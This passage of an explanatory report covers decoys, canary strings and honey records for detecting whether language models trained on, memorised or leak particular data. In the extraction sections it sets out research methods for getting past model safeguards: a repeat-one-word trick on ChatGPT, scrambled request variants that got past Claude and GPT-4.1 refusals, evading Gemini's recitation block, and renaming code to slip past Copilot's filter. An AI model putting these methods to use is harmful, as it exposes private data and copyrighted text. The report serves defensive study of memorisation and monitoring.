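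### Decoys in working organisations

In *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011), Malek Ben Salem and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University planted fake documents among people's own files to catch masqueraders, intruders who use someone else's account. The owners sometimes opened the decoys by accident, and the risk of this grew with the number of decoys. Adding decoys therefore improves detection, because a masquerader has more chances to open one, but it also causes more false alarms. The owner of a small set of personal files can learn where the decoys are, which is harder on a shared drive with hundreds of users.

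The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has run trials on a larger scale. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception*, the trials were meant to test how well decoys reveal intruders already inside a network, how well they keep detecting new ones, and whether attackers change their behaviour when they know that decoys are in use nationally.

The NCSC published the first lessons from its trials in December 2025. The trials involved 121 organisations and 14 suppliers, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics*, but only ten trials tested actual products. Most organisations thought that deception could be valuable, especially for detecting new kinds of threat. However, the NCSC found a lack of metrics for what the tools achieved.

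Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* summarises five findings. One is that badly configured tools can miss threats, create a false sense of security and even give attackers a way in. The tools also need regular updates as the network changes. These findings are useful for running decoys, but none gives a detection rate, a false positive rate or any other number that would answer one of the three questions.

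The trials also found that 90% of organisations preferred not to advertise their use of deception. The NCSC suggests that they may be missing a benefit, since some research indicates that attackers lose confidence when they believe decoys are present. Tularosa only partly supports this. Participants who were warned but faced no decoys reported fewer break-ins than unwarned ones (4.8 versus 8.4), but the difference was not statistically significant.

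The NCSC plans a deployment much larger than its trials. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants at least 5,000 decoy systems on the UK internet, 20,000 inside organisations' networks and 200,000 in cloud services, along with two million honeytokens. The deployment could supply the missing error rates if organisations recorded innocent contact with the decoys as well as attacks, and counted intrusions that the decoys missed but other methods detected.

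Suppliers have described the trials in stronger terms. *Beyond the Perimeter*, a post on the website of the security company Horizon3.ai, says the trials provided "impartial, real-world validation" of deception. The post promotes the company's product and says the company was a partner in the programme. Ferguson-Walter, who strongly favours decoys, wrote in 2022 that there was little public evidence on how well individual commercial products worked and no standard test for comparing them. She suggested that suppliers saw little benefit in publishing such results because customers did not demand them.

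### The US guidance

On 16 September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued its first guidance on decoys, which advises operators of critical infrastructure on planting fake systems, accounts and data. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* that the guide grew out of discussions with the agency's threat hunters, who search networks for hidden intruders, and its penetration testers, who break into networks to find their weaknesses. Chris Butera, the acting head of CISA's cybersecurity division, told Starks that decoys can be "very low-cost but actually high-fidelity".

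Penetration testers are well placed to judge decoys, since they know which ones have caught them. But the guidance is based on professional judgement, and Starks does not mention any trial or error rate behind it. The guide is a little more cautious than FDD's example of the nonexistent Jones. It says any interaction with a honeytoken "strongly suggests" malicious or otherwise unauthorised activity, which allows for the possibility that an employee opened the wrong file.

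Butera recommends decoys especially to organisations with few staff and little money, and points out that they can make their own honeytokens. A honeytoken costs so little that it could be worth planting for them even if it misses most intruders. The time spent on false alarms may be a bigger burden than the price, and neither Tularosa nor the published UK findings include an estimate of how many to expect.

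## Canary strings in training data

The owner of a canary string can check whether a finished model has memorised it. A network decoy, by contrast, works only if an intruder touches it. If the owner chose the string at random, they can calculate the check's false positive rate, whereas a company has to measure how often its traffic monitor flags innocent customers. But the check only provides evidence about what went into training and what the model retained.

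### Planting a canary and testing for it

The standard method comes from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The tester takes a sentence such as "The random number is" followed by nine blanks, and fills the blanks with random digits. The tester then adds the sentence to the training data, once or many times, and trains the model as usual. Nothing else in the data can help the model predict these digits, so if it gives them an unusually high probability, it has almost certainly memorised them.

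A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or single character), given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability P(x) of a whole sentence x. Carlini and colleagues work with a logarithm of it, which they call log-perplexity:

log-perplexity(x) = −log₂ P(x)

A lower value means a more likely sentence, and each drop of one point doubles the probability.

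The canary's log-perplexity is weak evidence of memorization by itself, because any good model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a lower log-perplexity than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. The tester therefore compares the canary with all the other strings that could have filled the same blanks, and sorts them from most to least likely. The canary's place in this list is its rank.

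In one experiment, researchers added the number 281265017 to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. Of the billion possible numbers, the model gave this one the lowest log-perplexity, 14.63. The next lowest was 18.56, for a number that differed by one digit and was about 15 times less likely under the model.

### Exposure

Someone who guesses blindly among R possible canaries needs about R/2 guesses on average. Someone with access to the model can instead try the candidates in order of likelihood, and will reach the true one after as many guesses as its rank. The model therefore cuts the work by a factor of (R/2) / rank. The base-2 logarithm of this factor is log₂ R − log₂ rank − 1. Carlini and colleagues drop the constant and call the result exposure:

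exposure = log₂ R − log₂ rank

For a nine-digit secret, R is 1,000,000,000 and log₂ R is about 29.9.

| Rank of the true number | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

Each extra point of exposure halves the rank. A canary that the model has not memorised is equally likely to land in either half of the list, so its median exposure is 1. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates. An exposure of 10 is the highest possible for a secret with 1,024 possible values, but with a nine-digit secret, an attacker would still need about a million guesses. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same formula for codes planted in fine-tuning data (the data for a later, smaller round of training) and also warns that the values depend on the candidate set.

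Scoring a billion candidates is slow, so testers usually estimate exposure. They can score a random sample of alternatives and count how many score better than the canary, but this works poorly when almost none do. They can also fit a smooth curve to the sampled scores and extrapolate. The extrapolated value can exceed the theoretical maximum of 29.9, which helps distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that ranks first by a wide margin.

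High exposure corresponds to a real risk of leakage. Carlini and colleagues always extracted nine-digit canaries from models when the estimated exposure was above 33, and never when it was below 31. Their search followed the most likely partial strings first and needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. A casual user might still have missed the secret, because the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0, while the canary began with 2.

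The researchers also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish sentences in e-mails. Its model trained on billions of word sequences, including canaries they had inserted between one and 10,000 times. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10, which put the canary in the top 0.1% of the alternatives but left extraction far from feasible.

### Why the random draw matters

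A data owner can use the same ranking to test someone else's model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. To test whether a model was trained on an article, the publisher ranks the true identifier among all possible identifiers and accuses the developer only if it is in the top k.

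Suppose the model never trained on the article or on anything influenced by its identifier. The model still ranks the candidates in some order, perhaps a very odd one, but that order has nothing to do with the publisher's draw. At most k of the R candidates can be in the top k, so the chance that the publisher happened to draw one of them is at most k/R:

false positive rate ≤ k / R

For a canary with nine random digits, accepting any rank in the top ten million gives a false positive rate of 1%, and accepting only first place gives a rate of one in a billion. An exposure of e or more occurs by chance with probability at most 2^−e, so an exposure of 10 or more has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring by chance alone.

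The bound doesn't depend on the model's size, its design or the rest of its training data, which is useful because developers rarely disclose these things. It holds only if the publisher draws the identifier uniformly at random and the draw doesn't affect any other text the developer collects. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a meaningless string in the hidden code of a web page, where an automated crawler will collect it but readers are unlikely to notice and repeat it.

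The publisher should also choose k before looking at the result. Testing 100 innocent models at a false positive rate of 1% would produce one false accusation on average. A court might also want proof that the identifier was drawn at random, since a dishonest publisher could query the model first, find a number to which the model already assigns a high probability, and claim to have planted it. The publisher could answer this objection by depositing the identifier with a third party before publication.

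Access can be a bigger obstacle, because ranking candidates requires the probability the model assigns to each one, which a service that returns only text does not supply. With such a service, the publisher would have to get the model to write out the identifier, which requires much stronger memorisation.

### Ordinary text offers no such guarantee

Without a canary, the publisher can try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. A typical method flags texts to which the model gives an unusually high probability. To measure how often the method flags texts that were not in the training data, one would have to train the same model without the text and check whether the method still flags it. An outsider does not have the training data or, usually, the money to do this. Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership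 inference on ordinary text cannot provide convincing proof, however good the methods become.

Researchers have tried to estimate the false positive rate by testing texts the developer cannot have used, such as articles published after the model's training cutoff. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may give them lower probabilities for that reason alone. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem but leaves very few articles to test, and the developer may have collected that source much earlier than the official cutoff.

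Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts can wrongly suggest that a model trained on the text, even though the author could have published one of the drafts instead. Zhang and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every passage of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model will probably still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because publishing the books led to reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter, which remain in the training data.

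Membership inference attacks also often flag examples that were not in the training data but closely resemble ones that were, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They point out that a company accused of using sensitive data could show this weakness to a judge or jury.

Recent methods are better but have not removed these difficulties. Researchers usually report results as an AUC, the probability that a test scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Wikipedia articles chosen to limit differences in date. Three older methods scored about 0.45, which is worse than guessing, and the best new one scored 0.61. It retrains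 the model to reconstruct the text in question, so it requires the weights and ordinary customers can't use it.

It scored 0.92 on scientific papers. However, the papers from outside the training data were all published after the cutoff, and Zhang and colleagues distrust this kind of comparison.

Ordinary text can still provide strong evidence if the model writes out a long, distinctive passage from it. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, which is enormous for several sentences of news prose. The evidence only counts if the prompt doesn't contain the passage, since almost any model will repeat a string on request.

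### How much repetition a canary needs

The k/R bound limits false positives but not misses. Whether a model memorises a canary depends on the canary's length, the number of copies, the model's size and the amount of other training data.

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted text can reveal what a model was trained on, much as mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to reveal copying. They generated nonsense passages with another language model and inserted each one into a different public-domain book in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights, which trained on 3 trillion tokens. They then tested how well the trained model could be used to distinguish these traps from similar passages left out of the data. The table gives the AUC of their best overall method, which adjusts for the probability that a second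 model assigns to each passage.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Training on 100 copies of a 50-token passage, perhaps two sentences, was almost undetectable. Detection worked best with 1,000 copies of a 100-token passage. The average book was about 98,000 tokens long, so adding that many copies would roughly double its length. This is impractical for most books, but a website could spread hidden copies over many pages. Meeus and colleagues put such a passage in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler collected it.

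Even an AUC of 0.75 is weak evidence if the owner has only one trap. At that AUC, the average trap outranks about 75% of comparable passages, but a passage the model never trained on would rank at least that high a quarter of the time. An owner with many documents can get stronger evidence by putting a different trap in each. If a model never trained on any of 20 traps, their average rank would be expected to be 50%, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. An average of 75% would be almost four standard deviations above that, which is strong evidence that the model trained on them.

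Other experiments needed far fewer copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They randomly chose how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256. For the larger model, trained on 500 billion tokens, a simple probability test had an AUC of about 0.54 after one copy, 0.73 to 0.90 after 16 (depending on the kind of text), and almost 1 after 64.

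The amount of other training data doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. In *Hubble*, 64 copies amounted to about one per 8 billion tokens. The trap model was trained on each book twice, so the most frequent traps appeared about once every 1.5 billion tokens, yet the model memorised them less well. Model size is a likely reason, since Wei and colleagues found that their larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text than their smaller one. The inserted texts also differed, so the studies don't give a general rule for how many copies are enough.

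*Hubble* found that models memorised the same texts less when trained on more data overall. The finished model did not retain texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, and it retained more when texts were inserted only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread out. A data owner controls neither factor, so a negative result may mean that the developer used the data early in training or with a great deal of other text.

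Owners control the wording of their traps, and Meeus and colleagues found that more surprising traps were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8 for the most unusual passages and 0.65 for the most predictable. But unusual text is probably also easier for a developer to filter out. The traps passed the common quality filters the researchers considered, though a string of random characters might not.

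### Removing duplicates

Repetition makes canaries detectable, but developers try to remove repetition from their training data because it wastes computing power and increases memorisation. Many remove near-identical documents, which does not affect a trap repeated within a single book. Some also delete any exact run of 50 or more tokens that appears elsewhere in the data. If this leaves one copy of a 100-token trap, the results above suggest an AUC of about 0.55.

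In 2024, Meeus and colleagues expected traps to remain useful for the foreseeable future, partly because searching terabytes of text for repeated passages takes a lot of computation. Two years later, three of them were more pessimistic. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) write in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that common methods would easily remove 1,000 identical copies.

One way to keep duplicate filters from removing a trap is to make each copy slightly different. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning a model on 100 books, each containing ten copies of a 100-token trap. Identical copies gave an AUC of 0.90, against 0.59 for a single copy. Changing four evenly spaced tokens in each copy lowered the AUC only to 0.86. The longest run shared by two copies then averaged 41 tokens, short enough to escape a 50-token filter. When the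 changes were at random positions, the average was 61 tokens, which is above the filter's threshold.

The 2026 paper measured how much inexact copies of a text add to its memorisation in four models from different developers. A copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced added 60% to 65% as much memorisation as an exact copy, and one with half replaced added 13% to 19%. Paraphrases by other language models added 13% to 34%, mostly because they kept some of the original words. A developer that paraphrases its training text would therefore weaken a canary considerably, even without looking for it.

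Both papers added the traps in a short extra round of training on a few million tokens, where ten copies have a large effect. The results make it plausible that varied copies would survive in a full-sized training run, but the number needed still has to be tested.

### The BIG-bench canary

BIG-bench is a large public collection of tasks for testing language models. If a developer trains a model on the tasks, its scores may overstate its ability. The collection therefore includes a canary, a long random identifier called a GUID. According to Shilov and colleagues, developers can search for the string and exclude the files that contain it from training, and anyone can later use it to test whether a model was trained on the benchmark.

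Some models can reproduce the canary string. If the string was not in the prompt and the model could not search the web, it almost certainly trained on text that contained the string. A random GUID has more than 10^36 possible values, so the model is very unlikely to have guessed it.

That text may not have been the benchmark. People also quote the string elsewhere, for instance when they discuss the canary, and a model could have memorised it from those pages without training on any of the benchmark's tasks. As more pages quote the string, it becomes weaker evidence that a model trained on the benchmark. The k/R bound still applies to the claim that the model trained on the string, but not to the claim that it trained on the benchmark.

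Reproducing a benchmark's canary string suggests that a model's developer failed to filter out every document containing it, since a complete filter would have removed documents that merely quote the string as well as the benchmark itself. Incomplete filtering is a much less serious fault than training on the test data.

A model that cannot reproduce the canary string may still have trained on the tasks. Someone may have reposted them without the string, or the developer may have deleted the string and kept the rest of the file. The model may also have memorised the answers but not the string. Wei and colleagues found that a model can memorise one fact from a document and miss another, and that a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on some benchmarks. Training on a single copy of a random string would usually leave too little trace in the model to detect.

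A future benchmark could put a different random string in each task file. If a model ranked hundreds of these strings unusually high, a few web pages quoting one or two of them would not explain it. Each string would appear less often, so most of the individual results would be weak, but the benchmark's owners could combine them in the same way as those from the 20 traps.

### Evidence of training, not of an attack

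What a canary shows depends on who planted it. When a developer plants one in its own training data, high exposure shows that the model can leak text of that kind. Carlini and colleagues tested whether real secrets leak too by training models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, a collapsed energy company. They extracted three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they looked for.

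The developer can then change the training. In the same paper, limiting the influence of each example and adding random noise cut a canary's exposure from 31 to about 3 or less, but made the model's predictions somewhat worse. Low exposure is less informative than high exposure, because real records may be longer, more frequent or easier to memorise than the canary. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorised.

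If a data owner plants a canary and finds it in someone else's model, that model was trained on the marked data or on something copied from it. The canary doesn't show how the developer got the data. A crawler may have collected it from a public page, an employee may have sold a private file, or someone may have extracted the text from one model and used it to train another. If the data was never public, the canary is good evidence of a leak, but the owner needs other records to find the route. A mark planted in a model's ordinary answers is a more direct test for copying through those answers.

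Neither kind of test can detect data extraction while it is happening. Customers' queries do not normally change the weights, so a canary's exposure is the same whether or not anyone is attacking the model. To catch an extraction in progress, the operator has to monitor live outputs, for example for honey records.

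## Honey records and the monitoring of outputs

An operator can compare its model's outputs with the training data. A match probably means the model recited something it memorised, but an honest user may have asked for it. Honey records, such as a fake customer's details planted in the training data, could make a match stronger evidence of an extraction attempt, since nobody has a good reason to want them.

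### How memorised text comes out

In most attacks, the attacker gets the model to write a great deal of text, then works out which parts are memorised. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, did this to GPT-2 with 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. Some samples started from an empty prompt and others from five to ten tokens of web text, so the prompts would have looked harmless.

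The researchers then looked for samples that were unusually easy for GPT-2 to predict. Repetitive text, such as the same sentence written twenty times, is also easy to predict, so their best method also ran each sample through an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so text that GPT-2 predicts easily but the program cannot shrink much is more likely to be memorised. The researchers selected 1,800 samples using various methods and, with OpenAI's help in checking the training data, found 604 memorised training examples among them (33.5%). Of the samples selected by the best method, 67% were memorised. Much of the text was news, error logs, licences and other widely copied material, but 16 examples contained private individuals' contact details. Some items appeared in only one training document.

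Chatbots are harder to attack this way because their developers train them to converse, not to continue whatever text they receive. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues first asked the model behind ChatGPT to repeat a few random tokens and carry on writing. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to copied passages of 50 tokens or more. They then asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often switched to unrelated text, some of which was copied from its training data.

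The trick raised the rate of copying about 150-fold. For $200, the researchers collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages, and they estimated that a larger budget could yield around a gigabyte. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal data. The trick did not work on the other production models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

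In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers sent them variants of the request with scrambled word order, odd capitals and swapped characters until one worked. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book, counting only near-exact matching passages of at least 100 words.

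| Model | Share of book extracted | Request variants needed | Cost of continuing | Longest run, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none | $2.44 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none | $8.16 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 | 821 |

These are single runs from August and September 2025, with settings tuned separately for each model, so they do not show which model memorised most. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model had already memorised heavily, yet most runs recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue it. When the researchers checked again on 9 December 2025, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

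### Comparing outputs with the training data

An operator could monitor a model's outputs for memorised passages using the same comparison that researchers use to count them. The operator would build a searchable index of the training text and look up each run of, say, 50 tokens in an output.

Nasr and colleagues did not have OpenAI's training data, so they indexed nine terabytes of public web text. They used a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it, so that a program can find any passage quickly. The index took up 45 terabytes. Building it and running all the searches took three weeks on one large computer, though they thought a better program could be much faster. They found copied text in 70 of 494 outputs using the index, and in 150 when they searched the web by hand. An operator can index its actual training data, so it should miss less.

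A Bloom filter is much smaller because it stores no text, only a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a phrase, a program converts it into several positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To check a phrase later, the program looks at that phrase's positions. If any bit is still 0, the phrase is not in the filter. If all are 1, it probably is, though other phrases may have set those bits. The filter therefore never misses a phrase it contains, but it raises some false alarms, at a rate the operator can calculate in advance.

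In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a Bloom filter for an 800-gigabyte training set. It took up 1.6 gigabytes instead of 40.5 because they left out ten-token phrases that appeared only once in the data. The smaller filter makes sense for licences and popular code, which models memorise because they are so common. But it could leave out a private person's address that appears once, the sort of text an operator would most want to protect.

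The operator also has to decide how long a match must be to count. Nasr and colleagues compared news articles with training sets that predated them, and found no shared passage longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations. To be safe, they doubled this to 50 tokens. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) describes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the standard in the field.

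A recent dispute shows how much this choice matters. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose, using services that the companies sell. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row from the 81 books they tested. Afterwards, the models copied single passages of more than 460 words, without any text from the book in the prompt. The researchers also reported that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

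Cooper accepts the long passages as real extraction but rejects the percentages. The percentages include any match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and a phrase like "two cups on the table" can match by chance. The summaries in the prompts may also have given away some of the wording. Liu and colleagues removed overlaps of five or more words with the prompt, and they report that the level expected by chance, based on comparisons with unrelated books, is well below their results. But when they trained on one novelist and tested on others, 77% of the words they counted as reproduced were in matches of only five to nine words, and under 6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Cooper's objection therefore seems right for most books, though not all, since passages of at least 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline*.

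A monitor that accepted five-word matches would flag almost every long output. It also has to ignore text that was already in the prompt.

Even a long match often has an innocent explanation. A programmer may ask for the text of a standard licence, and a teacher for a poem that is out of copyright. Models also sometimes produce memorised text that nobody asked for. Carlini and colleagues found a memorised passage among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published for a later model, GPT-3. Security analysts would call these cases benign triggers.

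The total amount of copied text an account receives is more informative than a single match. At a rate of 0.02%, an account that received 100,000 tokens would have about 20 copied tokens, which is less than one passage. At 150 times that rate, it would have 3,000, or up to 60 passages. The lower rate comes from strings of random tokens rather than real customers, some of whom often ask for licences, so an operator would have to measure the normal rate for its own customers. It could also give more weight to matches with text that appears in few training documents.

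### Filters in use, and how near-copies pass them

Some companies already compare outputs with existing text, mainly to avoid copying. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests computer code, has an option to block suggestions that match public code. According to Ippolito and colleagues, it blocked overlaps of about 150 characters in 2022. Google's Gemini has a similar safeguard against reciting copyrighted text. After several requests from Ahmed and colleagues, the service began to return empty replies with a link to an explanation. They mostly got past the safeguard by limiting the model's intermediate reasoning and asking it to leave out citation metadata.

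With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asking for 250 tokens at a time instead of 1,000 was enough to avoid refusals. But 250 tokens is five times the usual length for a convincing match, and the Harry Potter run took 480 continuation requests. A monitor that added up matches by account would have had ample evidence. Ahmed and colleagues could see only whether the companies withheld text. Any of the companies may have flagged the account without telling them, so the results are evidence about blocking but provide little information about detection.

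Near-copies are harder to detect. Ippolito and colleagues switched on Copilot's filter and gave it the beginning of a famous function from the video game *Quake*. Copilot did not complete it. When they changed the names in the code from English to French, Copilot wrote the rest of the function with French names. When they presented the code as a series of comments, it wrote the original. In other tests, Copilot's output passed the filter without these changes to the prompt, because it had different capitalization or spacing or contained small mistakes.

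The researchers then built a stricter filter of their own for some open models. Whenever the next token would complete a ten-token phrase from the training data, the filter forced the model to choose another. This prevented all exact copying of those phrases, but the models often wrote something almost identical, with a misspelling or an ampersand in place of "and". Without any filter, the models appeared to have memorised up to twice as much text when the researchers counted near-copies as well as exact ones.

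An operator can look for near-copies by scoring the similarity between an output and the training text, as plagiarism checkers do, but this method also raises false alarms. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their similarity threshold probably counted some text that no reader would call copied and missed some that readers would. Ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization is safer, but it does not catch copied code whose variable names have been changed to French.

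Some near-copies arise because the filter blocks the exact text, which pushes the model toward different wording. A monitor that only records matches would avoid this and give an attacker no sign that it exists, but the customer would still receive the text.

### The chance of hitting a honey record

A match against ordinary training text has to be long because short phrases are common. The operator chooses the text of a honey record and can include an e-mail address or account number that appears nowhere else, so a match of a dozen characters can be enough. This matters for personal data because an attacker may ask for a single address, which a monitor that requires a 50-token match would miss.

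Researchers have tested extraction and copying filters on deployed models, but the case for honey records in models relies on an analogy with databases and on arithmetic. Fake database records are one of the oldest kinds of honeytoken, according to *PHANTOM* (2026), which presents a system for generating decoys. *WiP* (2024) describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by improperly referring loan applicants to a private lender. When fake applications made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all of the misuse. That share is very high, and the bankers saw every fake in the list.

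The operator of a model would have to make do with far fewer. Suppose N records can come out of the model, h of them are honey records, and an attacker extracts n. If all the records are equally likely to come out, each one that the attacker gets has a chance h/N of being a decoy and 1 − h/N of being real. The chance that all n are real is (1 − h/N)^n, so

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − h/N)^n

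If 200 of a million records are decoys and an attacker extracts 10,000 records, about as many items as Nasr and colleagues extracted for $200, the expected number of decoys among them is 10,000 × 200 / 1,000,000 = 2. The chance of extracting at least one decoy is about 86%, or about 63% if the model memorised only half of them.

| Records extracted | Chance of a hit, 200 decoys memorised | Chance of a hit, 100 decoys memorised |
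|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 63% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Decoys detect bulk extraction well but are nearly useless against someone who wants only a few records. They are also slow, since with 200 decoys the first hit comes after 5,000 records on average. To have a 90% chance of a hit within the first 1,000 records, the operator would need about 2,300 memorised decoys.

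Spreading an extraction attempt over many accounts does not lower the chance of detecting a honey record, because the operator scans all outputs for the same strings. However, a single match identifies only the account that received that record.

### False alarms from ordinary recitation

Honest users sometimes receive memorised records too. If the model outputs 1,000 such records a month to them, the expected number of hits is 1,000 × 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.2 a month, or one false alarm every five months on average.

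That sounds very low, but attacks may also be rare. If one attacker a year extracts 10,000 records, the operator can expect 0.86 true alarms and 2.4 false ones a year, a precision of about 26%. Investigating three or four alarms a year is easy, so the detector would still be useful, but suspending every account with a hit would be unreasonable.

Requiring two different decoys to appear in the same account would remove nearly all of these false alarms, because an ordinary user who receives one recited record cannot set off two decoys. It would also lower the chance of catching the attacker from 86% to 59%, or from 63% to 26% if the model memorised only half of the decoys. An attacker with several accounts would be even harder to catch.

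The figure of 1,000 records a month could be much too low for a popular service. Suppose a service generates a billion tokens a day, and 0.02% of them belong to copied passages of at least 50 tokens, as in the first test by Nasr and colleagues. The service would then output up to 4,000 copied passages a day, or 120,000 a month. If honey records appeared among them as often as among the million records, there would be 24 false alarms a month. They would probably appear much less often, because most recited text is popular and honey records are not. The operator can measure the actual rate by counting hits in ordinary traffic for a few weeks before relying on any alarm.

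### Where a model differs from a database

Anyone who copies a database table also copies the fake rows in it, but a fake record in training data works as a decoy only if the model memorises it. The canary experiments suggest that this can take dozens of copies of the record, or more for the model to output it.

The operator has the weights and can check whether the model has memorized each decoy, for example by giving it the start of the record and seeing whether it completes the rest. Yin and colleagues' method of retraining a model to reconstruct a text might detect weaker memorization, but a decoy memorized that weakly would rarely appear in an output.

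An attacker may not come across a decoy that passes such a check. Nasr and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo, an open model, with random snippets of web text. Even after several hundred billion tokens of output, it had produced only about 35% of the training passages that it could complete when given their opening words. If the same were true of decoys, an attacker might be able to extract only 70 of the 200 that an operator had confirmed, and the chance of a hit in the example would be about 50%.

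The formula also wrongly assumes that every record is equally likely to come out. Nasr and colleagues considered estimating the total amount of memorised text the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking a catch and counting the marked fish in the next one. They rejected the method because some memorised strings are much more likely to appear than others. If each decoy is a tenth as likely to come out as a typical real record, the chance of a hit falls from 86% to 18%.

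Putting more copies of a decoy in the training data would make the model output it more often, but would also make it more conspicuous. When Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT, over 93% of the memorised strings appeared only once, and 0.05% appeared ten times or more, so an attacker who keeps receiving the same unknown customer's record may guess that it is a decoy. An alarm on outputs would still work, because the model has already written the decoy by then. An intruder in a network can recognise a fake machine and leave it alone, but someone extracting text in bulk has little control over which record comes next. An attacker who recognises a decoy can still avoid using it, so an alarm that waits for a message to a fake address is more fragile.

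Style can also give decoys away. An operator that needs thousands of fake customer records will probably have a language model write them. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator! (2024)* warns that such models tend to repeat patterns, which attackers could learn to spot. *PHANTOM* reports that earlier honeytoken research had not tested generated decoys against modern automated scanners.

Some attackers choose which text to extract. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, studied models that can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right. They fine-tuned open models on Enron e-mails and assumed that the attacker had a copy with the personal details blacked out. One model filled in 40.5% of the missing e-mail addresses correctly. These were research models trained to memorise the messages, so the rate is weak evidence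 about commercial services. An attacker who filled every gap would still encounter any decoys, since the fake addresses would be blacked out too, but an attacker who wanted only one person's address would not.

### Invented records and misled users

Language models make up plausible personal details, which could match a decoy by chance. Nasr and colleagues looked up the outputs that seemed to contain personal data and confirmed 85.8% of them. Most of the rest were presumably invented, though some may have been real because the index they searched was incomplete.

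Suppose a decoy's address is "j.smith" followed by four random digits. If the model generates 10,000 addresses of that form, about one will match by chance. Adding a second random detail, such as a four-digit customer number, and requiring both to match reduces the expected number of matches to one in 10,000. Longer random strings make chance matches even less likely, but they look less like a real customer's details. The operator can also query a model that wasn't trained on the decoys to check that it doesn't produce them.

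A user may also paste a honey record into a prompt, and the model may repeat it. This should not count as extraction from the model, but it is worth investigating because the user must have got the record from somewhere. A message sent to an address in a honey record is also worth investigating, since someone may have extracted the record through the model or copied the training files. To distinguish between these, the operator could store a second set of honey records with the training files but not train the model on them. A message to an address in that set would suggest that someone copied the files.

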